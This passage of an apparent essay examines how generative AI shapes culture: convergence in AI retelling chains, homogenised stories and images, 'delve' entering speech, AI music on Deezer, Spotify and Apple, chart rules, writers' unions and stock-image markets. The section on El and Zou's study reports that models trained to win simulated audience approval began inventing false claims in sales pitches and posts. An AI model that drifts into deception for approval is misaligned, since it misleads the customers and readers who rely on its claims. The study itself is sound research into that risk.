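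How much of a change counts as production bias depends on how finely it is broken down. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) gives the example of a listener who hears a story with parts ABCDEF and retells it as ADE. The story as a whole has changed, but if its six parts are considered separately, three survived and three didn't, which looks like selection. This supports the view that generating is a kind of choosing, but the choosing happens inside the reteller, and a ranking of finished stories does not control it.

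Perez and colleagues tested language models for attractors. They took 20 texts by human writers and had a model rephrase each one, take inspiration from it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then did the same to the result, and so on in a chain of 50 steps. They ran five chains for each text with each of six models on each of three tasks, or 1,800 chains in all. They measured an attractor's strength by comparing how far apart texts were at the start and at the end. If two texts that began 1,000 characters apart in length typically ended 200 apart, the strength would be 0.8.

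Some attraction appeared in every condition, and it was weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued one. This suggests that the less an instruction specifies, the more the model's own tendencies determine the result. A short prompt for a ballad specifies far less than a request to rephrase one.

The choosing was fixed in this experiment because each text had exactly one successor. Given the same originals and instructions, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. So a change of maker can change the works even when nobody selects among them. The experiment had no human chains, so it cannot show whether people would have changed the texts less.

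Some attractors also reflect earlier choices by people. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, fell quickly to almost nothing, and developers train models to avoid it. When Perez and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, tuning seemed to strengthen the pull on toxicity but weaken the pull on reading difficulty. They suggest that tuning creates strong attractors where people largely agree and weaker ones where tastes vary. People also choose which models to use, as Han and colleagues point out, so users could abandon a generator with an annoying habit, but they would have to notice the habit and have another generator to switch to.

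### Lighthouses and moderate opinions

Pictures can drift further than texts. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had an image generator draw a picture from a sentence. A second model described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. They repeated this for 100 rounds without retraining either model. They did 700 runs, using 100 very different opening sentences at each of seven randomness settings for the describing model.

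One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to the library itself, and finally to a luxurious red room. The 700 endpoints fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The researchers called the result "visual elevator music". When they paired four image generators with four describing models, the pictures again formed clusters. The choice of describing model explained about 14 percent of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, compared with 0.2 percent for the choice of image generator.

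As in the text chains, nobody chose among the outputs. A statistical rule for sorting the final descriptions produced the 12 groups, and one group covers sports and action in general, so the chains did not end in just 12 pictures. The instructions may also have contributed to the result. They asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which suit a lighthouse better than a car park, and the word limit forced the generator to fill in most of the details again each time.

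*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive images in a similar loop were also mostly alike from the second round. This is weaker evidence, because separate loops can settle on different images.

The models that Hintze and colleagues used were already old in 2025, but newer ones also repeat the same imagery. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image generators depict abstract ideas, GPT-Image-2 drew marriage three times and repeatedly used wedding rings and hearts. For freedom, it drew open arms or released birds. Other generators produced different pictures. People would probably draw plenty of rings for marriage too, so a cliché alone doesn't show that a machine's bias differs from a human one.

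An experiment with news and opinion gives better evidence of a difference. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass texts through chains of 100 steps, and repeated each chain 100 times. At each step, the model received a message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent.

In one test, ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners but ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their certainty scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. By the end, the scores clustered around 4.4, and nearly all of the original range was gone. Emotion also faded. An ecstatic post about a new job, written partly in capital letters, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of intensity.

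Human retelling usually changes stories differently. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite earlier research in which people's expressions of doubt faded with repetition and emotional material spread more easily. Nettle describes an experiment in which people preferred to read the more disgusting versions of stories and also made stories more disgusting when they retold them. If chains of models replaced chains of gossiping people, the same news could therefore become calmer and more uniform, a change that readers' tastes alone would be unlikely to produce.

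The comparison is imperfect because the human results come from different experiments with different instructions. Asking for the important parts also encourages cuts, and people given the same request would have cut a good deal too. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words and kept only about 9 of its 26 tracked facts. The town's name always survived, while quotations and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within a few steps.

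Readers remembered fewer facts from texts that had been through the chain than from the originals, but rated them as more credible and polished. In terms of the Price equation, an audience like this would add to the generator's bias.

### People and machines on the same task

Experiments with machines alone can't settle whether replacing people with machines would matter, because people converge too. Hintze and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chain of people each learned a relationship between two quantities from examples, then passed on what they had learned to the next person. The chain tended to end with an upward-sloping straight line, whatever relationship it began with.

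Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had people and machines write stories in the same six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each stage, and for others a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo did. No audience chose which stories continued. The researchers measured how much stories from the same prompt differed, on a scale where 0 means identical in content. The machine stories were more alike, scoring 0.19 against 0.53 for the human stories. Readers rated the machine stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35.

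Two of the machine chains, which had no contact with each other, each produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. Two human chains with the same prompt produced different stories, one about an AI that happily wakes up and the other about a group of scientists who are afraid that an AI will wake up.

Human revision had a strong bias of its own. The human stories became more alike from draft to final version, by 0.11, while the machine stories became slightly less alike, by 0.02. One human draft had drifted to a young man asleep on a bench, and the next person turned the scene into an AI waking up, as the prompt required. So people changed the stories more in revision than the machines did, but the machine drafts were already very similar to one another.

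The gap may be slightly overstated. Li and colleagues discarded some submissions that told much the same story about a dragon and a world without pain, because they suspected an outside source. That was reasonable if the participants had used a chatbot, but it also removed similar stories from the human side. Also, one model produced all the machine stories, while dozens of people wrote the human ones. That crowd is the fairer comparison for judging what happens when a whole population turns to the same model. But it would be fairer to judge a model's imagination against a single novelist, who might also repeat herself if she wrote 24 stories from four prompts.

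Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied that situation directly in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They asked people and the language model Qwen3 for very short stories and for hypotheses about odd events, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a huge cloud was drifting past, or that aliens were draining the stars' energy. Three of the model's answers all involved dark matter. In other conditions, people finished the model's drafts or the model finished theirs. The researchers collected 50 works for each task and condition.

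They worked out how variety depends on the share of people who use AI, which they call x. If someone picks two works at random, the average difference between them is

(1 − x)² × H + x² × M + 2x(1 − x) × D

where H is the average difference between two human works, M between two works made with AI, and D between one of each. Suppose H is 0.5, M is 0.2 and D is 0.6. Variety is 0.5 when nobody uses AI and rises to 0.52 when a fifth of people do, because the machine's works are unlike anything people write. It then falls to 0.475 when half use AI and to 0.2 when everyone does. A population could therefore enjoy some extra variety from AI before losing much more.

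In the experiment, variety generally fell as use of the model rose. It fell fastest when people copied the model's answer, and less when they contributed something themselves. Average quality went up, and copying saved the most effort, so each person had a reason to use the model even though variety fell when everyone did. Li and colleagues trace this pattern to a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which story ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but different writers' stories more alike.

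Nguyen and colleagues preserved more variety by mixing different models and personas and by giving people a larger part in the process. Li and colleagues found that having a person write only the plan increased variety without lowering creativity ratings, and the gain lasted through all the later machine stages. Curators have fewer options, because they can't avoid a phrase that appears in every song available to them, even if there are a million to choose from.

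These experiments leave out choosing. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) included it in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*. They arranged 879 people and many copies of GPT-4o in grids of 25 places. For 25 rounds, participants picked a neighbour's story, elaborated on it and passed it on. Every grid began with the same story, about a man called John whose cat was playing with his lost key.

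People mostly kept John, the cat and the key. In the grids with only machines, the stories moved towards the universe, dreams and dancing. These stories were the most varied at first but became less so. Grids that were half human and half machine started out less varied but ended up the most varied. This fits the formula if human and machine stories differ enough.

The result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found human stories far more varied than machine ones. This is probably because the stories shared a starting point. People tend to stay close to the original, so their stories remain alike when they all begin with the same one, and Shiiku and colleagues measured variety by the words that stories had in common.

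But the grids changed who chose the stories as well as who wrote them. The cosmic stories may have come from GPT-4o's writing, from its choices among its neighbours' stories, or from both. An experiment could separate these effects by having people make all the choices while machines write all the stories, and then the reverse. The study of disgusting stories measured choosing and retelling separately in people, so the method exists.

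### Delve

The word "delve" is the closest thing outside the laboratory to the phrase that nobody asked for. Early versions of ChatGPT used it far more than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since extended, looked for the word in speech, because people who write it may have pasted it from a chatbot. They analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, after removing episodes that sounded scripted.

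Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining usage trends for other words that had risen and fallen with it before the chatbot's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44 percent more than this estimate. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though only 13 of those increases were statistically clear.

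The study did not hold curation fixed, since podcast platforms kept recommending episodes throughout. But it is hard to see why a recommender would have begun to promote episodes containing "delve" just after ChatGPT appeared. The rise also hardly changed when the researchers left out the channels that used the word most. The timing fits too, since the words ChatGPT favours showed no comparable rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of its actual release date.

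They also tested how a chatbot affects individual speakers. In a guessing game with 496 people, the chatbot called an object by one of two names, such as "mug" or "cup". Three minutes after the game, when describing new pictures aloud, people used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. The researchers had told the chatbot which word to use, so the result shows that people pick up a machine's vocabulary even when the machine didn't choose it. They might have picked up just as much from a human partner, which the experiment did not test, but no human partner can talk to hundreds of millions of people as a chatbot can.

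The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, when OpenAI released a newer model free of charge and people were learning to recognize the word as a sign of chatbot writing. By the end of the data, speakers used it 15 percent less than the estimate on science and technology podcasts, and 35 percent less in a general sample of podcasts, where the earlier rise had been slight.

Newer models use "delve" less, which could explain why the word returned to its old level but doesn't easily explain why it fell below that level. People probably began to avoid it, and their choices outweighed the models' remaining bias toward it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their old levels, perhaps because fewer people associate them with a machine.

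## How much machine-made work reaches an audience, and who decides?

ChatGPT's tendencies could spread because hundreds of millions of people asked it for text and read the results. Most generated songs have no such audience. They sit in a streaming catalogue until a listener searches for them or the service recommends them. A music generator's tendencies matter little to culture if people don't hear its songs, so its share of the catalogue has to be measured separately from its share of listening.

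### Half the deliveries and very little of the listening

Deezer publishes the fullest figures on both uploads and listening. In January 2026 it received 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 39 percent of its deliveries, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Number of fully-AI tracks uploaded daily* (2026). Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) puts the share at about 44 percent by spring. In June it passed half on peak days, at 90,000 tracks a day. Listening did not rise with uploads, and these tracks still made up 1 to 3 percent of streams in October.

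Many of those streams were not real listening, since up to 85 percent of streams of these tracks were fraudulent in 2025. The rate across the whole catalogue was 8 percent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If the 85 percent rate still holds, genuine plays are 15 percent of that 1 to 3 percent, or 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. This is a low estimate, because 85 percent is the highest rate Deezer found. It also combines a 2025 fraud rate with a 2026 listening share, and fraudsters may have since given up or learned to hide better.

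The same rough arithmetic suggests that generators did not create the fraud problem. Fraudulent plays of AI tracks would make up between 0.85 and 2.55 percent of all streams, or at most about a third of the 8 percent that are fraudulent. The rest of the fraudulent plays were of tracks that Deezer counts as human-made. People were already running fake listeners before generators gave them a cheaper source of songs.

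All of this depends on Deezer's detector, which looks for traces that generators leave in the audio, usually too faint for people to hear. Deezer says it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day when 90,000 of each arrive, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and mislabel fewer than nine human ones. These rates are Deezer's own claims about a product it sells, though the chart publisher Billboard trusts the detector enough to use it. The detector is meant for fully generated music. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026).

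Another detector found a lower share of AI-generated music among new releases. SubmitHub, a service through which musicians send songs to playlists and blogs, analysed more than a million tracks released in July 2026. MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* reports that 23.2 percent were fully AI-generated and another 15.3 percent contained AI audio that people had modified. The two companies may be looking at different sets of tracks, or their detectors may disagree. Machines could be making a quarter or a half of new music, but almost nobody chooses to listen to the machine-made tracks.

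### Three explanations for the small audience

Deezer says machine-made tracks get so few listens because it keeps them out of recommendations and playlists. That is plausible, because an unknown act with no concerts or radio play has few other ways to reach new listeners. But Deezer also sells a tool for detecting such tracks, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

Some AI music has found a large audience elsewhere. An Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", made with AI-generated vocals and drums, had more than 38 million Spotify streams by August 2026, according to TechSpot. An AI country singer called Breaking Rust had more than two million monthly listeners there. Both figures date from before September, when Spotify began excluding AI personas from its recommendations. These examples show that music with a generated voice can succeed. But they are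 two hits selected from tens of millions of tracks, and the first is a version of a song that has been popular since 1989.

Deezer's explanation is harder to apply to Apple Music. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* describes an April interview in which Apple's Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service are fully AI-generated, but that they account for less than 0.5 percent of listening. According to Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026), Apple relies mostly on checks at the distributor, which has to label tracks and show that the training data was used with consent. If Apple's recommender otherwise treats AI tracks like any others, they are attracting little listening even without an exclusion rule. However, Apple can identify them with its own software and could be demoting them without saying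 so. Apple's figure may also include fewer fake plays than Deezer's, because Apple Music has no free tier and a fraudster has to pay for each fake account.

Many listeners are reluctant to hear machine-made music, but that reluctance is hardly enough to explain a listening share below half a percent. In the 2026 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 41 percent of people who use streaming services said they would like to filter out fully generated songs. Wendel reports that 61 percent said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year. The groups overlap, since a person can be curious once and want a filter afterwards.

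People also have trouble acting on a dislike of AI music unless someone tells them what they are hearing. In the previous year's survey, 97 percent failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, they did worse than chance, since one in eight would pass by guessing. They had probably mistaken machine songs for human ones. If so, few people are rejecting the sound, and those who reject AI music may be reacting to the label, which Deezer has attached to such music since June 2025. The Madonna cover suggests that knowing about the AI does not always put people off either. AP's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* reports that the cover spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 and was still in fourth place in late August, while the industry argued about it.

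The last explanation is that most new songs get few plays, whether people or machines made them, as Hirsch's overproducing record companies knew. Comparing half of deliveries with 1 to 3 percent of streams exaggerates the gap, because deliveries are all new and streams include fifty years of old favourites. Suppose that songs less than a year old get 10 percent of all streams, and that machines made half of those songs. If listeners treated human and machine songs alike, the machine songs would get 5 percent of all streams rather than 50. That is still 11 to 33 times the 0.15 to 0.45 percent that may be genuine.

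Part of what is left probably comes from who uploads the tracks and why. An operator who uploads ten thousand songs to collect royalties on bot streams has no reason to promote any of them, whereas a band that spent a year on an album will at least tell its friends. Deezer now plans to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months, which suggests there are many of them. It has not given a comparable count of unplayed human-made tracks.

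Crowding must explain some of the gap, and Deezer's exclusion rule very likely explains some too. The rule's share is uncertain because nobody was trying to find listeners for most of the tracks it excludes.

### One track in a playlist

In November 2026 Deezer published a figure that seems to suggest the opposite. Of more than 53,000 people who joined in October from other streaming services, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Deezer compared this with the Ipsos survey, in which 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures come from different groups of people. If the groups were the same, at least 31 percent would have had an AI track while believing they had none, because 74 and 57 add up to 31 more than 100.

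Most people can have at least one AI-generated track saved even if such tracks are a tiny share of all saved tracks. Suppose that each person has 300 saved tracks and that every track has the same small chance, q, of being AI-generated. The chance of having none is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. For 43 percent of people to have none, q must be about 0.28 percent, or one track in roughly 355. That is in the middle of the estimated range for genuine streams. With 100 saved tracks per person, q would be about 0.84 percent, and with 1,000 it would be about 0.08 percent.

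AI tracks are spread less evenly across real collections. Someone who saves long playlists of sleep music probably has dozens of them, and a jazz collector may have none. With this clustering, the average share would have to be higher to reach 57 percent of people. People who change services are also not typical listeners, and some may have come to Deezer to get away from AI music.

Still, the figure shows that generated songs had reached most of these people in small amounts, on services with looser rules than Deezer's. They had also kept the songs, which bots don't do. This suggests that listeners don't reliably reject machine-made music, and is consistent with the idea that they accept what a playlist gives them.

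### What the rules cover

Platforms' policies on AI-generated music now range from bans to labels. In January 2026, Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, prohibited music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI" (Ars Technica, *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*, 2026). Tidal keeps fully AI-generated tracks but labels them and, since 15 July, has paid no royalties on them (The Fader, *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare*, 2026). Qobuz announced in February that it would tag AI tracks and remove those that impersonate artists or manipulate streams (Music Business Worldwide, *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*). Apple requires content providers to disclose any track in which AI made a material part, and labels it "Made With AI" (Barmack, *Apple Music’s Big AI Test*).

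Since mid-September, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose public identity seems to be an invented, photorealistic person, and by default it leaves their music out of all recommendations. Spotify states that the badge is "not about how the music was made". The badge appears to cover Xania Monet, whose lyrics a human poet writes, but not a profile that releases generated piano music under an invented name with a photograph of a lake.

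Spotify has other ways to catch the piano piece. It removed more than 50 million tracks of "slop and spam" from its recommendations in 2026, and Houghton says it finds them partly through skips and listeners' complaints. It also keeps fully synthetic tracks off its editorial playlists when it can identify them. But people rarely skip or report music they are sleeping through, so the method should work best on songs that annoy people and worst on background music.

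Record charts changed their rules in the same year. In July the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents record companies worldwide, and several other bodies introduced two labels for recordings, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", according to ARIA (2026), the Australian industry association. *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) reports that major and independent labels backed shared chart rules later that month. Australia applied them from the chart of 31 August. A recording that uses generative AI now qualifies there only if it is "substantially human made" and raises no concern about manipulated streams. ARIA can remove a recording after it has charted and ask for a number-one award back, and artists can appeal with evidence of their own work. A spokesperson told reporters that AI lead vocals or key instrumentals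 would probably disqualify a release, which would probably rule out the Madonna cover.

The United States has been slower to act. Stereogum reports that AI-generated music could still enter Billboard's charts as of August, and that one such song, Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz", had reached the Hot 100. Billboard planned to label these songs rather than remove them, although the major labels wanted it to use the Australian test.

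These rules mostly apply to the recording. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that they ignore AI-assisted songwriting and could not be enforced if they covered it. A singer could take her words and melody from a chatbot, record them with a band, and pass every test. That gap matters a great deal for production bias, because a phrase that generators overuse can reach the charts in a human voice, much as "delve" reached podcasts through human speakers.

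### Who is doing the choosing

The people who write these rules have interests of their own. Most services divide their royalty money according to each artist's share of streams, so every play of a generated track slightly reduces what everyone else earns. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said that rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the recorded music that her association exists to represent. She also promised that the charts would remain a "transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes". It is hard to see how a chart could leave out a song that was the second most popular in the country and still be that.

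Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, makes the same complaint about recommendations. He argues that services already know how to demote spam and bad music, and that excluding AI artists as a class protects a group of producers rather than listeners' taste. The fraud figures are a partial answer to him, since a service has a practical reason to distrust a category when most of that category's streams are fake. That doesn't justify hiding an AI act with a real following, and Spotify lets followers of such an act keep getting its music in their recommendations.

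Listeners have less say on Deezer. The switch it plans to introduce in December affects only search results, and the plan gives listeners no way to ask for AI music in recommendations. Sahoo's index counts the curation decisions that a person can override, so the switch would raise Deezer's score a little, but excluding AI music from recommendations would not.

### What containment says about the dispute

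Between January and June 2026, the number of AI tracks arriving at Deezer rose by half, but there is no sign that listening rose with it. If the exclusion rule is the reason, that strongly supports the view that curation matters more than production, since a service can receive any number of machine-made songs and still play people something else. It also counts against the more pessimistic arguments about cultural disempowerment, at least for now, because people disliked a change in their culture and acted on it.

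But the services had to change how they curate music. Ordinary ranking doesn't depend on who made a work, whereas Deezer and Spotify now sort works by maker before ranking them. They would have needed this rule less if ordinary ranking had been enough to keep generated music away from people. They also had other reasons for it, since bots can manipulate recommendations with fake plays and artists were angry. Even so, machine production forced a change in curation that no flood of human songs had, which modestly supports the view that production is the new element.

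Containment also depends on whether the platform wants it. Deezer gains by keeping generated tracks out, because its subscribers and suppliers mostly dislike them and other people collect the royalties. A service that owned the generated music would gain by letting it in, as Spotify gained from its commissioned background tracks and Kuaishou gains from its generated advertisements. OpenAI built its Sora app and Meta built Vibes as feeds of generated video, so excluding machine-made work would leave them with no content. Deezer uses its control over recommendations to limit the reach of generated tracks, but other platforms could use the same control to spread machine-made work, and a few companies would again make that decision.

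Machine-made music is easier to contain than most other machine-made culture. Recordings usually reach the large services through distributors, who can require that machine-made tracks be labeled, and generators leave detectable traces in the audio. Anyone can publish an article on the web without a distributor, and once a person has edited a chatbot's draft, there may be little left to detect. A search engine can still rank the article low, but it would have to assess the article's quality, which is harder than finding a trace in a sound file.

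### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Distributors commonly send the same recording to several services at once, which creates a natural test because only the curation differs. Researchers could take a few thousand AI tracks and a few thousand human ones with the same release date and genre, all from artists with no earlier following, and count genuine plays on a service that excludes AI music from its curation and on one that doesn't.

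Suppose the AI tracks average 1,000 plays on the open service and 100 on the strict one, while the human tracks average 1,000 and 500. The human tracks get half as many plays on the strict service because it is smaller. The AI tracks get a tenth as many, so the exclusion rule accounts for the remaining factor of five. Taste doesn't explain the gap, since listeners on the open service play both kinds equally. If the AI tracks had averaged only 200 plays on the open service and 100 on the strict one, the rule would have made no difference, and the cause would be something about the songs or their labels. If both kinds got almost no plays on either service, the cause would be crowding.

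Spotify changed its rule on a known date, which allows a second test. Comparing how the monthly audiences of acts like Breaking Rust and similar human acts changed after mid-September would show how much the machine-made acts owed to recommendations. New listeners are a better measure than total audience, since Spotify can still recommend an act to its existing followers. Spotify also introduced the badge at the same time as the exclusion, so some people may have left because of the badge.

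Only a streaming service could separate those two effects properly. It would recommend the same AI tracks to randomly chosen listeners, label them for half of the listeners, and mix in human tracks at the same rate. If people skipped the AI tracks more often than the human ones even without a label, they would be reacting to the music. If they did so only when they saw the label, they would be reacting to the idea of a machine. Deezer has the detector, labels and listeners to run this test within weeks, though it would have to recommend some AI music after telling listeners that it doesn't.

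## Were human creators a restraint, and what is lost without them?

Until recently, only people could decide whether to write a song, even if a service like Deezer decided whether to recommend it. If songwriters, reporters and illustrators used their control over what got made to limit what firms did with culture, replacing them removes that limit as well as changing the cost of a song, but if they mostly made whatever firms paid for, the main loss is their livelihoods.

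Human creators might have acted as a restraint in four ways. They could refuse work, alone or through a union. They had professional norms, such as a reporter's rule against inventing quotations. Each new work took them time and money to make, which limited how many a firm could try out. And they drew on experiences that audience data do not record, such as a divorce or a bad year at work, so they sometimes made things that no one would have commissioned based on a ranking.

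### Refusing alone and refusing together

One writer's refusal rarely stops a work from being made. If 90 percent of writers would turn down a dishonest advertisement and a firm asks 20 of them, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the firm will probably find someone to write it. Spotify likewise found someone when some of its editors objected to commissioned background music.

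Refusal matters more when a project needs many people at once. If a propaganda office has 20 staff, and each has a 10 percent chance of quitting in protest or talking to a journalist, the chance that nobody does is about 12 percent. If generators let two people do the work, the chance rises to 81 percent. Real offices hire people who are unlikely to object, so both chances are higher in practice, but a smaller staff still means fewer people who might object.

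A union lets workers refuse together instead of one by one. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. According to the Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations, the contract that ended the strike guaranteed rules on AI, minimum staffing for writers' rooms and continuing payments for streaming work.

Under the rules set out in *Know Your Rights* (Writers Guild of America, 2026), nothing that AI writes counts as literary material. If a studio hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must treat her as the first writer and cannot pay her only a rewrite fee. It must also tell her which material came from AI. She may use AI herself if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require her to.

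The AI terms in the WGA deal don't ban generated scripts, but they remove one reason to use them, which was to get a screenplay for the price of a rewrite. According to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, the agreement also did not explicitly forbid using scripts as training data. The guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or other law prohibited it.

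The next contract, which writers approved in April 2026 and which runs until May 2030, added little. It keeps the 2023 protections and requires companies to notify the guild when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. According to the WGA's summary, the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. That is much weaker than a right to be paid or to say no. Screen Daily reports that 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 after the strike.

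Film and television actors approved their own four-year contract in June without a strike, with about 19 percent of eligible members voting (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Producers may use AI performers only if they bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital avatar (*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*). The union expects this to limit AI performers to a handful of cases. Much will depend on arbitrators, since a studio could argue that a performer who never ages adds value to a long-running series.

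The Hollywood contracts are good evidence that organised creators can slow their own replacement. But their AI terms cover pay, credit and employment, not the content of the stories, so even if a guild won every such term, its members could still be paid to write propaganda.

### Training a model to win

Professional norms could matter even when nobody refuses a job. A copywriter who agrees to advertise a watch case may still refuse to say it is silicone if she doesn't know what it is made of. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what language models do under similar commercial pressure.

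El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the comments. After training the models on 1,024 items for each task, El and Zou tested them on 1,024 new ones and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or harmful content.

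The trained models became slightly more persuasive. In contests against the untrained versions, judged by a simulated audience, their best win rates were 56.3 percent for sales, 54.9 percent for elections and 57.5 percent for social media, where 50 percent would be a tie. The improvement in sales pitches held with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

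False claims mostly increased too, though from a low level. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. In Llama's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose from 2.3 to at most 2.6 percent, or about three more pitches in a thousand. El and Zou tracked five kinds of false or harmful content in each model, and only one of the ten rates fell. That was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which dropped from 7.8 to 5.5 percent while the posts became more popular.

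The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deception by 5.7 percent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose again, but election disinformation was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

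The false claims were often small. One pitch for a watch case mentioned its "soft and flexible silicone material", which was not in the product description. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. Nobody had told the models to invent such details. Probably some drafts happened to contain them, the audience liked those drafts, and training made similar ones more common.

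### Would human copywriters have done the same?

El and Zou did not test human writers, so their experiment cannot show that machines are worse. People wrote clickbait and false advertisements long before language models, and copywriters earning a bonus for each sale might well exceed Llama's 2.6 percent.

A copywriter usually knows when she is making something up, and she may be ashamed of it or worry about losing her job. The models' training used only the choices of a simulated audience, with no penalty for falsehood, and that audience had no way to check a claim. El and Zou suggest that real customers could punish invented claims because they know things from outside the advertisement. American law also forbids deceptive selling whether a person or a machine writes the pitch, so a careful seller has reason to check it.

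AI developers can also impose norms. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. Such a rule reaches further than a copywriter's scruples because it applies to all of a developer's customers rather than a single employer. But El and Zou found no similar barrier for sales or social media, and people who download an open model can train it as they like.

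A fair comparison would give people and models the same product descriptions, the same reward for winning and several rounds of feedback. If people eventually stopped exaggerating while the models continued, that would be evidence that norms restrain people. If both went equally far, the incentive would be the problem, as critics of the attention economy have argued.

Companies can also sell more without deceiving people. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which an online retailer added generative AI to its service. The four applications that worked were worth about $5 a year per consumer because more people bought something, which the study attributes mainly to easier shopping. Smaller and newer sellers gained the most.

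### A marketplace that let AI images in

Cost is the easiest of the four restraints to study, because generators reduced it suddenly. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam examined a large marketplace for stock images, the generic pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but for legal reasons it excluded AI images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam could then compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images were allowed, with searches for brands such as Starbucks, where they mostly weren't. Every image cost buyers the same, so AI sellers could not compete on price.

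Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives revised estimates of the effect:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers wanted the AI images, and total sales of images made without AI fell. The number of artists selling such images fell by about the same proportion, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. Some of the missing artists may have switched to AI rather than left. But the remaining sales became more concentrated among a few sellers. In the 2025 version, a standard measure of this concentration rose by more than a third for images made without AI.

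Some people gave up before they faced much competition. Output of images made without AI fell by about 14 percent in the first six months after the announcement, before the policy took full effect. These sellers were mostly independent artists, and the platform could change its rules without their agreement.

The effect on variety is less certain. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam found that AI increased it, but Goldberg's 2026 summary says that the AI images are heavily concentrated in certain kinds of picture, which may limit their value, and that human artists have moved into niches. The rise in quality also needs caution, because the measure could miss a loss of originality. The 2025 version defined quality as an image's predicted chance of selling, based on what had sold before AI arrived, so a picture unlike anything buyers had wanted before would probably score badly.

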